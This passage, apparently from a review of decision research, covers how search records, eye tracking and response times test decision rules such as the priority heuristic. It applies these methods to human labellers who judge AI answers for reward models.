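In his 1976 study, Payne hid information and had participants think aloud, so his conclusions didn't rest on the index alone. *Contingent Decision Behavior*, his 1982 review of this and similar work, reports that people choosing between two options tended to use compensatory rules. With more options, they tended to use noncompensatory ones, such as eliminating any option that failed on some attribute. In the 1976 study, 17 of the 18 participants changed in this way, as did 14 of 25 in a 1978 study by Payne and Myron Braunstein. Search also became more attribute-based as options were added, but this change was less marked, and some of it could be due to how the index is calculated.

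By contrast, Payne found no evidence in 1976 that adding attributes changed the rule people used. Richard Olshavsky reached the same conclusion in 1979, although his participants became more selective about which attributes they examined.

Effort is a natural explanation for the effect of adding options. Payne and colleagues broke each decision rule into small steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted how many steps a computer needed to apply it. Weighted adding took 28 steps on average for two options with two attributes and 400 for eight options with eight attributes.

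They then simulated ten rules and measured how much of weighted adding's improvement over random choice each one achieved. When the attribute weights were similar and some options could be worse than others on every attribute, adding up the ratings without weights achieved 89% of the improvement with about half as many steps. When the weights were very uneven, take-the-best achieved about 90% with roughly 40% as many steps.

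Weighted adding did badly with a limit of 50 steps. In one setting it achieved only about 20% of the improvement it would have brought with unlimited time, because it often ran out of steps before considering every option. On the same measure, a version of elimination by aspects that starts with the most important attribute fell only from 69% to 56%. So a person in a hurry would do well to compare all the options on one or two important attributes.

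To see whether people do this, Payne and colleagues had 16 students choose among four gambles in Mouselab. Each gamble paid between 1 cent and $9.99, depending on which of four events occurred. The events had the same probabilities for every gamble, so the probabilities worked like attribute weights. For half the problems the students had 15 seconds to look up information, and for the rest they had as long as they wanted. Another ten students did the same with a limit of 25 seconds instead of 15. Afterwards, the experimenters played out one of each student's choices for real money.

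| Measure | No limit (16 people) | 15 seconds (same people) | No limit (10 people) | 25 seconds (same people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the most likely event | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the more important information, and change their decision rule only if that isn't enough. The data strongly support the speeding up. The evidence for a change of rule is weaker, since the index moved by only 0.06 with the 15-second limit, a borderline result (p = 0.059). The students also divided their time more unevenly among the attributes, which fits a shift towards noncompensatory rules. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich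 Hoffrage later found more attribute-based search under time pressure in a task with right and wrong answers, so the effect is probably real.

The spread of the probabilities mattered more than time pressure. When one event was much more likely than the others, the index fell from −0.12 to −0.37 among the 16 students and from 0.12 to −0.13 among the ten. Uneven probabilities make it safer to look at one attribute and ignore the rest, and the students seem to have noticed. Neither table size nor the difficulty of the rules can explain the change, because the table stayed the same and uneven probabilities don't make weighted adding take longer. The students met the different kinds of problem in random order, so the same people were changing how they searched from one problem to the next.

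### Comparing one attribute at a time

In 1983, Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher argued that people choosing between two options often compare them attribute by attribute, because this takes less effort than evaluating each option separately. One rule they proposed is a form of tallying. In 2014, Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart recorded eye movements during choices among three options and found that people repeatedly compared pairs of options on a single attribute.

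Early Mouselab studies suggested that people search in two stages, first comparing options by attribute and then examining the remaining options one at a time. But Wedel and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which people, before choosing, switched several times between comparing two or three products on one attribute and looking at two or three attributes of one product. A single index for the whole decision averages over these switches, so someone who alternates evenly between the two kinds of search could have an index of zero, the same as someone opening boxes at random in a table with equal numbers of options and attributes.

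A chooser can compare options attribute by attribute and still make trade-offs, as Perkins and Rich (2025) illustrate in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. They let two rhesus monkeys choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. The height of one coloured bar represented a drink's sweetness, and the height of another represented its probability. The colour determined whether a taller or a shorter bar meant a better value.

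This coding allowed Perkins and Rich to test how the monkeys compared the drinks. If the monkeys worked out an overall value for each drink, they should have had trouble when the two bars for one drink used opposite codes. If they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, they should have had trouble when the two drinks used opposite codes. Their accuracy fell only when the two drinks used opposite codes. Their gaze also moved most often between matching bars. Yet a model that added weighted sweetness and probability predicted their choices better than one that multiplied them. The monkeys apparently compared one attribute at a time but still let an advantage on one make up for a disadvantage on the other.

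Perkins and Rich also recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that many researchers believe computes the overall value of options. At any moment, only about 10% of the neurons tracked both attributes of the chosen drink in the way an overall value would require, while 20% to 30% tracked a single attribute. When a monkey looked at a sweetness bar, some neurons tended to fire more if that drink was sweet and less if the other drink was. The pattern reversed about 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at the other bar.

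This is unusually direct evidence for comparison by attribute, but it comes from two monkeys, and at any one time no more than about 10% of neurons responded clearly to the attribute the monkey was looking at. Recording neurons also can't show that a choice depends on them. The study also revealed a limit of eye tracking. When one drink was better on both attributes, the two monkeys looked at it first 76.5% and 68.5% of the time. They must often have judged the bars with their peripheral vision, before making any of the eye movements a researcher would use to reconstruct the decision.

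### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

An 84% chance of winning $20 and a 24% chance of winning $70 are both worth $16.80 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated it in 1971 and found it again in a Las Vegas casino. According to Payne's review, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but replicated it in 1979. The effect persisted with higher stakes.

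Kim and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they made 100 choices between such gambles and priced 100 gambles one at a time. The price was the smallest sum for which they would give up the gamble. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters could draw a random offer at the end. A participant whose price was below the offer received the offer, and one whose price was above it played the gamble. Each pair of gambles came up twice, and the table counts a preference only when someone made the same choice both times.

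| | Choosing | Pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured the safer gamble | 66% of pairs | 28% of pairs |
| Favoured the long shot | 13% of pairs | 61% of pairs |
| Looks at a gamble's probability | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Looks at a gamble's amount | 3.9 | 6.7 |

For 37% of pairs, participants chose the safer gamble both times and then put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred for fewer than 1%. Participants' attention fit this pattern, as they looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing.

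Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the task changes the weights of the attributes. They fitted the formula p × a^α, where p is the probability of winning, a is the amount and α controls how strongly amounts count. On average α was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. In the example, the safer gamble scores higher when α is 0.77 (8.4 against 6.3), and the long shot scores higher when α is 1.03 (19.1 against 18.4). The change in weights therefore predicts the direction of the reversal, but it seems too small to explain its size. When participants had chosen the safer gamble both times, they priced the long shot $10.37 higher on average, while the formula gives a gap of only about 70 cents in this example.

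The number of looks is not a direct measure of weight either. When people priced gambles, their answers gave probability and amount nearly equal weight, but they still looked more at amounts. Position on the screen also affected gaze more than the type of attribute did. The top attribute got 5.7 looks on average, and the one below it got 4.8. This doesn't explain the shift between choosing and pricing, because half the participants saw probabilities on top and half saw amounts. But an experimenter who always put price above quality could easily conclude that people care most about price.

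Payne's review describes other cases where the wording or the type of answer changed how people decided. In a 1976 study by Rosen and Rosenkoetter, people compared options by attribute more when they chose between them than when they rated each on a 100-point scale. Aschenbrenner described the same gambles in two ways, first as a chance to win one sum or lose another, and then as a stake paid in advance for a chance at a larger prize. The final outcomes and probabilities were identical, but people's rankings under the two descriptions were almost unrelated.

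The process a researcher observes therefore depends partly on how the question is asked. A preference model fitted to choices between gambles could predict those choices well and still get many of the prices people put on gambles wrong, even for the same people and gambles on the same day. Developers who collect human judgments of AI answers face a similar problem, because they can ask people to choose between two answers or to rate each one separately. The gamble experiments don't show how much the format matters for AI answers, but they give developers a good reason to check before treating choices and ratings as interchangeable.

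### Whether looking changes the choice

People look longer at the option they go on to choose. In the experiment with invented objects, participants spent about 56% of their looking time on the object they picked. The object they looked at last was the one they picked 68% of the time when they had to add up its parts, and 76% of the time when they had to recognise it as a whole. Looking at something may make it more attractive, or people may look at the option they have already settled on, perhaps to check it before they answer.

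Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues found that people's gaze shifts towards the option they will choose in the last half to three-quarters of a second before they respond, and proposed that looking at an option and liking it reinforce each other. But a preference can form much earlier. In a 1989 think-aloud study of decisions about real estate, Henry Montgomery and Ola Svenson found that the option people chose had received more attention and more favourable comments well before the end.

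Experiments can separate cause from effect if the researcher controls where people look. In 2008, Carrie Armel and colleagues varied how long people looked at each of two items and found that looking longer at an item could make people more likely to choose it. Wedel and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that gaze and choice influence each other, although they note that some researchers disagree. Marketing studies that change a package or a shelf position and then measure both gaze and choice are less conclusive. A bright package might draw the eye and also make the product seem better, so it could raise sales even if the extra looking had no effect.

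Whether attention changes the weight of an attribute matters more for preference models, but the evidence for this is weaker. Kim and colleagues suggest two experiments, neither of which they ran. The first would make people look equally at probabilities and amounts, which should make preference reversals rarer if attention drives the weights. The second would force people to look at an option's weak attribute. This might make them less likely to choose that option, although looking longer at an option as a whole usually makes people more likely to choose it.

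A Mouselab study by Eric Johnson, Payne and Bettman displayed some probabilities as awkward fractions, such as 399/456 instead of 0.875. People then spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities and reversed their preferences more often. But the fractions were harder to use, so the extra time may reflect the effort of working them out, and the difficulty may have changed how people decided.

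### Differences between people

The effects of the number of options, the spread of the weights and the wording of the question are well established, at least as tendencies, but how any one person will search is much harder to predict. Both of Payne's studies of the number of options found large individual differences in whether people searched by option or by attribute. Kim and colleagues found that people who looked more at the safer gamble when choosing were also more averse to risk. But people's tendency to look at one attribute more than the other didn't predict how often they reversed their preferences. That analysis included only 22 people, nearly all of whom reversed often, so it could easily have missed a connection.

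In a much larger study, *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) examined whether people with different politics attend to different attributes. They analysed 1,451 people in the US who made repeated choices between two options in an online version of Mouselab. In the choices the researchers analysed, one option paid a larger bonus and the other caused less carbon pollution. The researchers paid the bonus from one randomly selected choice and used emission certificates to make its carbon consequences real.

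Wyss and colleagues measured attention by subtracting the time people spent looking at bonuses from the time they spent looking at carbon, then dividing by the total. Democrats scored 0.08 higher than Republicans on this scale, which runs from −1 to 1, so they spent about 4 percentage points more of their looking time on carbon. The difference in choices was larger. Democrats had about twice the odds of choosing the lower-carbon option, so if a typical Republican would choose it half the time, a typical Democrat would choose it about two-thirds of the time.

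Recent extreme weather in a participant's county didn't change the gap between the parties. But people who attributed extreme weather more strongly to climate change looked more at carbon and chose the lower-carbon option more often, even after the researchers controlled for party.

Wyss and colleagues conclude that political differences emerge during the search for information, before the choice. This is true within each trial, since people have to open boxes before they can choose. But participants made 30 decisions and knew from the start that every one would involve a bonus and carbon emissions. A person who had already decided to take the money had little reason to open the carbon boxes. The difference in attention may therefore have resulted from what people had already decided to care about. The study can't show whether getting Republicans to look longer at the carbon figures would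 have changed their choices.

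## Whether process data can reject a preference model

Inferring a person's decision rule from search records is hard. The records may be more useful for testing a rule that is stated precisely enough to predict which information a person will look up. The priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles, is a good test case because its inventors and critics argued for years about what such records showed.

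### A rule without trade-offs

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between gambles without weighing money against probability. If each gamble pays one of two amounts and nobody can lose money, the rule has three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
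2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose one gamble pays €100 with probability 0.3, another pays €40 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise pay nothing. Both have a minimum gain of zero, so the first step doesn't separate them. The chances of getting nothing are 70% and 40%, a difference of 30 points, so someone following the rule picks the €40 gamble and stops. Someone who maximised expected value would pick the €100 gamble, because it is worth €30 on average and the €40 gamble is worth €24.

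Someone who followed the rule literally would still pick the €40 gamble if the other prize were €1,000. Brandstätter and colleagues avoid this by limiting the rule to difficult choices, in which the expected values aren't strikingly different.

The Mouselab program hides the information for this choice behind eight boxes: two amounts and two probabilities for each gamble. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people read everything once before they apply the rule. Someone following the rule should then return to the two minimum gains, and next to their probabilities, and ignore the prizes. Someone calculating expected values should go back through each gamble in turn, pairing every amount with its probability.

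### How well it predicted choices

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the rule on 260 problems from four earlier studies. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, compared with 79% for the best of three theories in which people weigh and add. Cumulative prospect theory, one of the three, predicted 77%. These theories have adjustable parameters, and Brandstätter and colleagues took the values from other datasets to avoid fitting noise. When they instead fitted cumulative prospect theory to the same choices they tested it on, it predicted between 87% and 99% correctly, depending on the dataset.

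It is easier to predict what the majority will choose than what each person will choose. If 41 people each had a 60% chance of choosing as a rule predicts, the majority would agree with the rule about 90% of the time. In a later experiment by a team that included the heuristic's inventors, the heuristic predicted 62.6% of individual choices and prospect theory predicted 58.9%.

Hilbig (2008) also pointed out, in *One-reason decision making in risky choice*, that the gamble that wins on the deciding attribute often has other advantages. People may therefore choose it for several reasons and still appear to follow the rule.

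The rule also did badly when expected values were far apart. In one problem, one gamble offered 88 with probability 0.74 and the other offered 19 with probability 0.86. The rule predicts the second, but most people chose the first. In a separate set of 450 problems, the rule was right only slightly more than half the time on the quarter of problems where expected values differed most.

Response times gave the rule some support. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students as they chose between gambles. For gambles with two outcomes, the median time was 9.3 seconds when the rule needs only its first step and 10.1 seconds when it needs all three. But the rule reaches its third step only when the gambles are similar on the first two attributes, and many other rules would also predict slow choices between such gambles.

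### Three of 28 tests

*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) used Mouselab to test the steps of the priority heuristic directly. The heuristic captured some of the variation in how much people attended to amounts. It failed to account for their frequent moves between an amount and its probability, which you would expect from someone who combines the two.

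In *Postscript* (2008), Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied that only 3 of the 28 tests had gone significantly against the heuristic, while 11 had gone significantly in its favour and 14 were not significant. If the heuristic had no bearing on search, we would expect fewer than one of the 28 tests to favour it significantly by chance, so 11 is a real success. But the 14 inconclusive tests aren't successes, because the heuristic predicted differences that the data didn't clearly show. Brandstätter and colleagues agreed that the test about moves between amounts and probabilities, which went against the heuristic, was more important than the others.

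In that test, Johnson and colleagues divided the number of moves between an amount and its probability by the number of moves between gambles on the same item. They took a ratio above 1 as evidence that people evaluate each gamble separately. Brandstätter and colleagues replied, more convincingly this time, that a person who does this should have a ratio of 4, and a person who compares the gambles item by item should have a ratio of 0.5. If half the people do each, the average ratio is 2.25. A group could therefore average well above 1 even if most of its members compared item by item.

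*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) then compared the heuristic with a rival model in which people deliberately multiply amounts by probabilities and add the results. The team included all three inventors of the heuristic. They gave 40 students 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values. The table covers the six pairs that the heuristic decides at its second step, as it does with the €100 and €40 gambles. Both models' predictions include the initial reading of all eight boxes.

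| Measure | Priority heuristic | Multiply and add | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look-ups per choice | 12 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Moves between an amount and its probability | 50% | 57% | 37.5% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 20% | 29% | 19.4% |
| Moves between gambles on the same item | 30% | 14% | 23.2% |
| Share of look-ups on minimum amounts | 33% | 25% | 25.2% |
| Share on probabilities of the minimum | 33% | 25% | 19.0% |
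| Share on maximum amounts | 17% | 25% | 30.3% |
| Share on probabilities of the maximum | 17% | 25% | 25.5% |

The heuristic predicted the moves better than its rival did, here and in the other 18 pairs, but it was wrong about what people looked at. It predicted few looks at maximum amounts in these choices, and those amounts received the most. It also predicted that people would make 10, 12 and 14 look-ups when it stops after one, two and three steps, but they made 13.2, 12.8 and 11.9.

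The multiply-and-add model predicted the shares of look-ups more closely than the other model did, but this is weak support because opening boxes at random would produce the same even split. About a fifth of the moves were of a kind that neither model predicts.

### What the evidence refuted

Much of the most damaging evidence against the heuristic came from choices. In *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, Klaus Fiedler (2010) varied several attributes of gambles together to test whether the effect of one depends on another. The heuristic predicts that the probability of the worst outcome matters only when the gambles' worst outcomes are close, but in Fiedler's data it mattered more when they were far apart. Overall chances of winning, which the heuristic ignores, also affected choices. In four further studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people integrate attributes and very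 few show the preference cycles the heuristic predicts.

I think this rules out the priority heuristic as a general account of how people choose between gambles, though some people may use something like it for some choices where the expected values are close. In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues used only pairs of gambles for which the heuristic and prospect theory predicted opposite choices. The heuristic predicted about 62% of choices correctly when the expected values were close, but only 25% when one was at least five times the other. People also compared the gambles item by item slightly more often when the expected values were close, as they would if they used a different rule for those choices.

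The heuristic's failure does not show that people do the arithmetic either. In those easier choices, a rule that ignored probabilities and added up each gamble's possible payoffs predicted people's choices as well as expected value did. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues cite a 2011 eye-tracking study by Andreas Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold as evidence that prospect theory predicts choices well but gets the process wrong. Glöckner and Herbold favoured a third kind of account, in which people combine many pieces of information quickly and automatically, without calculating.

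Defenders of prospect theory could reply that it never described a process. Jarecki and colleagues point out that the theory multiplies transformed payoffs by transformed probabilities but doesn't specify which the mind transforms first, or whether it transforms both at once. Someone has to specify those steps before a record of look-ups can contradict them. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues think it is reasonable to put choices first when judging a theory meant only to predict choices, but that process data should count equally when a theory is meant to describe the process. The priority heuristic is meant to describe the process, so it should be tested against look-ups even if it predicts choices well.

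### Testing a rule and its linking assumption together

A decision rule predicts look-ups only when combined with a linking assumption, such as "people look again at whatever they are comparing". If the prediction fails, either the rule or the linking assumption could be wrong.

How much a failed prediction should count against the rule depends on how sure we are of the linking assumption. Suppose we start out 50% confident in the rule, and the look-ups then show a pattern that has a 5% chance of occurring if the rule and the linking assumption are both true, and a 50% chance otherwise. If we were certain of the linking assumption, then by Bayes' theorem our confidence in the rule should fall to 9%. If we were 80% sure of the assumption, our confidence should fall to 22%, and if we were 50% sure, to 35%.

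The dispute over the priority heuristic involved several assumptions of this kind, one of which was an initial reading phase in which everyone opens every box at least once. Without this phase, a person who opened the prize boxes in the €100 and €40 example would seem to be breaking the rule, although the rule does need the largest prize to set its first threshold. Including the phase removes that apparent violation, but the rule then makes a much weaker prediction about what happens afterwards. Brandstätter and colleagues had described the phase in 2006, so they didn't invent it to escape the Mouselab results. But they also admitted that Mouselab data rarely show when reading ends and choosing begins.

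The two sides even disagreed about what the heuristic predicts. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people look at minimum amounts less often when the heuristic stops after one step than when it needs three. Pachur and colleagues replied that the heuristic doesn't predict this difference, because a person compares the minimum amounts once in either case.

Pachur and colleagues responded to their awkward result by questioning another assumption, that people look more often at what matters more to them. They found that people looked more often at the amounts on which the gambles differed most, perhaps because two similar numbers are easier to remember. They also tried four rules that put the maximum amounts first, and none predicted choices better than chance. This is a reasonable argument that looks don't measure importance, at least in these gambles. But they arrived at the explanation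 after seeing the data, and it rests on only 24 pairs of gambles. If looks don't track importance, the tests the heuristic passed by predicting more looks at amounts are also weaker evidence for it.

Screen layout matters too. On the search index that Böckenholt and Hynan proposed, where a higher value means more search within each gamble, the data from Johnson and colleagues gave 5.1 for choices the heuristic settles in one step and 4.5 for those that need three. The corresponding values were 0.87 and 0.31 in the data from Pachur and colleagues, who suspect that part of the difference between the studies came from a line that Johnson and colleagues had drawn between the gambles. A display detail with no bearing on the theory could therefore have decided this test.

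Researchers can test a linking assumption separately by telling people which rule to follow and recording what they do. Pachur and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yin Su and colleagues in which people who followed a weigh-and-add procedure looked at all the information about equally often. An even split is therefore a well-founded prediction for people who deliberately multiply and add. Teaching people the priority heuristic would show whether they look back at the minimum amounts or remember them from the first reading.

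### Combining choices, times and confidence

In 2009, Andreas Glöckner proposed a method that relies less on any one linking assumption. It uses a person's choices, response times and confidence ratings together. For each candidate rule, the researcher calculates how likely the person's whole record would be if they had followed that rule:

likelihood of the record = likelihood of the choices × likelihood of the times × likelihood of the confidence ratings

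The choice part assumes that the person follows the rule except for a constant rate of error. For times, the rule has to predict only which problems take longer and the relative sizes of the differences. The method estimates the overall size of the effect from the data, without a fixed value for how long a step such as comparing two numbers takes. It treats confidence the same way. The rule that makes the whole record most likely is the best candidate for that person.

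Suppose two rules predict the same choices on 40 problems, but each predicts slower answers on a different half, and the halves overlap only by chance. The person follows the first rule and takes about 22% longer on the problems where that rule predicts slower answers. If times vary from problem to problem by a typical amount (a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale), they make the first rule only about three times as likely as the second. With 160 problems, the ratio rises to about 130. Confidence ratings would add to this evidence if the two rules also predicted different ratings. In simulations, the method identifies the right rule if the effects on times and confidence are large enough.

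Using several measures helps most when their linking assumptions can fail independently. A slow computer mouse would distort response times but probably not confidence, while tiredness might distort both. The method picks the best rule from the researcher's list, so it can strongly favor one rule even when the person used another that is not on the list.

Classifying each person separately avoids a problem that Brandstätter and colleagues pointed out, where a mixed group's average ratio of 2.25 describes none of its members. *(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory* (2019), a handbook chapter on Mouselab, lists understanding differences between people as one of two main advantages of process data. The other is that researchers can compare several theories at once.

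### What could reject a reward model

The priority heuristic could be put to all these tests because it includes an order in which people examine attributes and a rule for when they stop. A neural reward model includes neither, so no record of what people looked up or how long they took could contradict it.

Once somebody adds a claim about how labellers decide to the reward model, process data can test that claim. The claim might be that labellers consider accuracy and clarity but not length, that they give up a fixed amount of clarity for each extra point of accuracy, or that they stop reading an answer once they find a serious error. With suitable assumptions linking the data to the decision process, the data could reject any of these claims about labellers, though the reward model's scores might still predict their choices just as well as before.

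A simpler model with visible weights needs the same kind of addition. Suppose a linear reward model gives accuracy three times the weight of brevity. Pachur and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that looks track weights, so labellers may not look at accuracy three times as often as at brevity. Jarecki and colleagues distinguish models that predict steps from models whose weights researchers estimate from the choices themselves. Such weights measure how attributes relate to choices, and naming one "accuracy" doesn't make it evidence about a process.

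### A test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether labellers add up weighted attributes or compare answers on one attribute at a time. The developer should start with two models that predict existing choices equally well, since a difference in predictive performance would complicate the comparison. The first model scores each answer on accuracy, clarity and brevity, weights the scores by 3, 2 and 1, and chooses the answer with the higher total. The second chooses the more accurate answer if the accuracy scores differ by at least 2 points, and otherwise the clearer one.

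The next task is to find pairs on which the two models predict different processes. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, note that this gets harder as researchers add more rules and more measures. Here are two useful pairs:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
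| Pair 1, A | 8 | 5 | 5 | 39 |
| Pair 1, B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Pair 2, C | 7 | 8 | 5 | 42 |
| Pair 2, D | 8 | 5 | 5 | 39 |

Both models choose A and C. The totals differ by 3 in each pair, so someone who adds the ratings should find the pairs about equally hard and need all six ratings each time. Someone using the other rule needs only the two accuracy ratings in the first pair but four ratings in the second, so the second pair should take longer. If people read every rating once before applying their rule, the adder should make 12 look-ups in each pair, and the person using the other rule should make 8 in the first and 10 in the second. The developer should write down which version is the prediction before collecting data.

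Then the developer should simulate labellers who follow each rule, with realistic errors, repeated looks and mouse slips, and check that the analysis recovers the right rule. Some of the simulated labellers should open boxes at random, because an analysis that classifies them as adders would repeat the problem with the even split. The simulation would also show how much data the test needs. In Pachur and colleagues' first experiment, the standard deviation of look-ups per choice was 7.6. If all the variation occurred within each person, detecting a difference of two look-ups in one labeller would take more than 200 pairs of each kind. Some of the variation was between people, so the real number is probably lower, but a session of 20 pairs wouldn't be enough.

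The developer should only then record real labellers' look-ups, times and confidence, preferably with at least two screen layouts. If the conclusion changes when the ratings move from rows to columns, the results reflect the layout as well as the labeller.

The last step is to change an attribute, such as raising B's clarity from 6 to 10. B's weighted total becomes 44, so an adder should switch from A to B. Someone using the other rule should stay with A, which is still 2 points more accurate. This is an outcome test, and supporters of outcome tests could fairly ask why the developer didn't run it first. The look-ups help explain the result. A labeller who stays with A without opening the clarity boxes didn't have the information needed to make a trade-off. One who opens them and still chooses A may have decided that clarity can't make up for an error, or may simply give it less weight than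 the model does. B's clarity is now at the top of the scale, so the developer can't raise it further to separate those two explanations, but narrowing the gap in accuracy might.

If the adding model predicts the choices but not the look-ups, Jarecki and colleagues would conclude that mainly its account of the intermediate steps needs rethinking. A developer who only wanted predictions could keep using the scores, but should stop describing them as the way labellers weigh answers. If the model predicts the look-ups but not the choices, any part of it could be wrong.

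Recording what labellers attend to is harder with real AI answers, because accuracy and clarity aren't shown in separate boxes. A labeller looking at a sentence might be checking a fact or admiring the style. Researchers can work around this by planting an error in a known sentence. If labellers reject an answer and stop reading once they find a serious error, those who notice the planted one should skip the rest of that answer and choose the other. If they mention the error afterwards but read to the end, and sometimes choose that answer anyway, then they don't follow this rule, even if the reward model predicts their choices accurately.

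## Whether response times and gaze help to recover preferences

Look-ups and response times can provide evidence against a claim about how people decide. Some economists and machine-learning researchers also use response times to infer preferences that choices alone don't reveal, including how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

### Chosen more often, valued less

How often someone chooses A over B shows how often they value A more, but not how much more. Tastes and perceptions vary from one occasion to the next, so economists treat the difference in utility (how much more the person values A than B) as a fluctuating quantity and ask about its average. Suppose someone picks A 60% of the time. If A is ahead by 1 on those occasions and B is ahead by 3 on the rest, the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the person values B more on average despite choosing A more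 often.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from this problem. No choice frequency reveals a preference unless you assume something about the fluctuations, which economists call noise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise is symmetric, meaning that the difference in utility between two options is as likely to be above its average as below it by any given amount. The option chosen more often then also has the higher average utility.

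Symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a choice between a lottery that pays 20 with a 5% chance and a sure payment of 1. The person values an amount of money m at m^α, where α varies with their attitude to risk and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. They take the lottery only when α is above 1, so they choose the sure payment 60% of the time. But the lottery is worth up to 2.3 more to them than the sure payment when α is above 1, and at most 0.8 less when α is below 1. On average, they value the lottery about 0.05 more than the sure payment.

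This average depends on how we compare utility across the person's different moods. If we counted every utility difference in a cautious mood as three times as large, the person's choices would stay the same, but the sure payment would have the higher average utility. Response times offer a common scale for comparing moods, if we accept an assumption about what makes people choose quickly.

### Counting choices at every deadline

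Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger, whichever option it favours. Their method doesn't require knowing how much faster. The assumption has a long record. Moyer and Landauer showed in 1967 that people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and Dashiell found a similar pattern for favourite colours in 1937. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, also note that response times often fall as preferences get stronger.

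Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that the person makes within time t. The data reveal that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, for every t:

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t)

In other words, the person must have picked A at least as often as B within any deadline you set. This works because choices made within a given deadline, say two seconds, come from occasions when the difference exceeded some amount d. If the person picked A at least as often as B within that deadline, then differences larger than d favour A at least as often as they favour B. When that holds for every d, the average difference can't favour B.

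Now suppose the person picks A in 60 of 100 choices, but 25 of the 30 fastest choices go to B. The condition fails, so the data don't show which option the person prefers. The condition also fails in the lottery example, both for the lottery and for the sure payment. Among the fastest 27% of choices, the person would choose the lottery about three times as often as the sure payment, but over all choices they would choose it less often. So the method wouldn't detect the lottery's small advantage, but it also wouldn't report a preference for the sure payment, as an analyst who assumed symmetric noise mistakenly would.

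If the usual assumptions are right, this caution does not, in principle, prevent preferences from being recovered. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any model with symmetric noise and their added assumption about speed produces data that meet the condition for the preferred option. Standard drift-diffusion models also produce data that meet it.

With symmetric noise, response times can also predict choices between options that the person has never compared. Suppose they pick A over a reference option 80 times in 100, and B over the same option 60 times in 100. The method compares the response time of the 50th fastest choice of A with that of the 50th fastest choice of B, and predicts that the person prefers A to B if the time for A is shorter. It uses the 50th fastest because a symmetric difference in value exceeds its average on half of all occasions, so this response time marks the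 average difference.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that the 2021 study predicted 81% of new snack choices correctly in this way. They then applied the method to two datasets of repeated choices between gambles and correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices. The standard methods they tried predicted at most 60% correctly on the first dataset and 59% on the second.

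That large gap doesn't isolate the contribution of response times, because the standard methods also relied on an assumed formula for how people value money. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added a stronger assumption about noise to predict exact choice frequencies, the response-time method lost its advantage. The method also requires many repeated choices between the same two options, and developers rarely ask a labeller to judge the same two AI answers dozens of times.

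### A preference as a drift

Most work on response times in reward learning uses the drift-diffusion model, which makes up for scarce data with stronger assumptions. In the simplest version, evidence starts at zero and changes by an average of v per unit of time, where v is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Random noise adds a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person picks A (coded as +1) when the evidence reaches +1/2 and B (coded as −1) when it reaches −1/2.

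At the moment of choice, the evidence is always half the choice code, so its average is half the mean choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence must also equal v times the mean time. Setting the two equal gives:

mean choice / mean time = 2v

To find the mean choice itself, consider exp(−2v × evidence). The drift pulls this quantity's average down at exactly the rate at which the noise pushes it up, so the average stays at 1 until the person chooses. If p is the probability of picking A:

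p × e⁻ᵛ + (1 − p) × eᵛ = 1, so p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, where v is the difference between the two scores. The mean choice is p − (1 − p), which equals tanh(v/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the mean choice by 2v gives a mean time of tanh(v/2)/(2v). When v is 1, the mean choice is 0.462, the mean time is 0.231 and their ratio is 2, so halving the ratio recovers v.

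| Drift v | Share picking A | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 | 2 |
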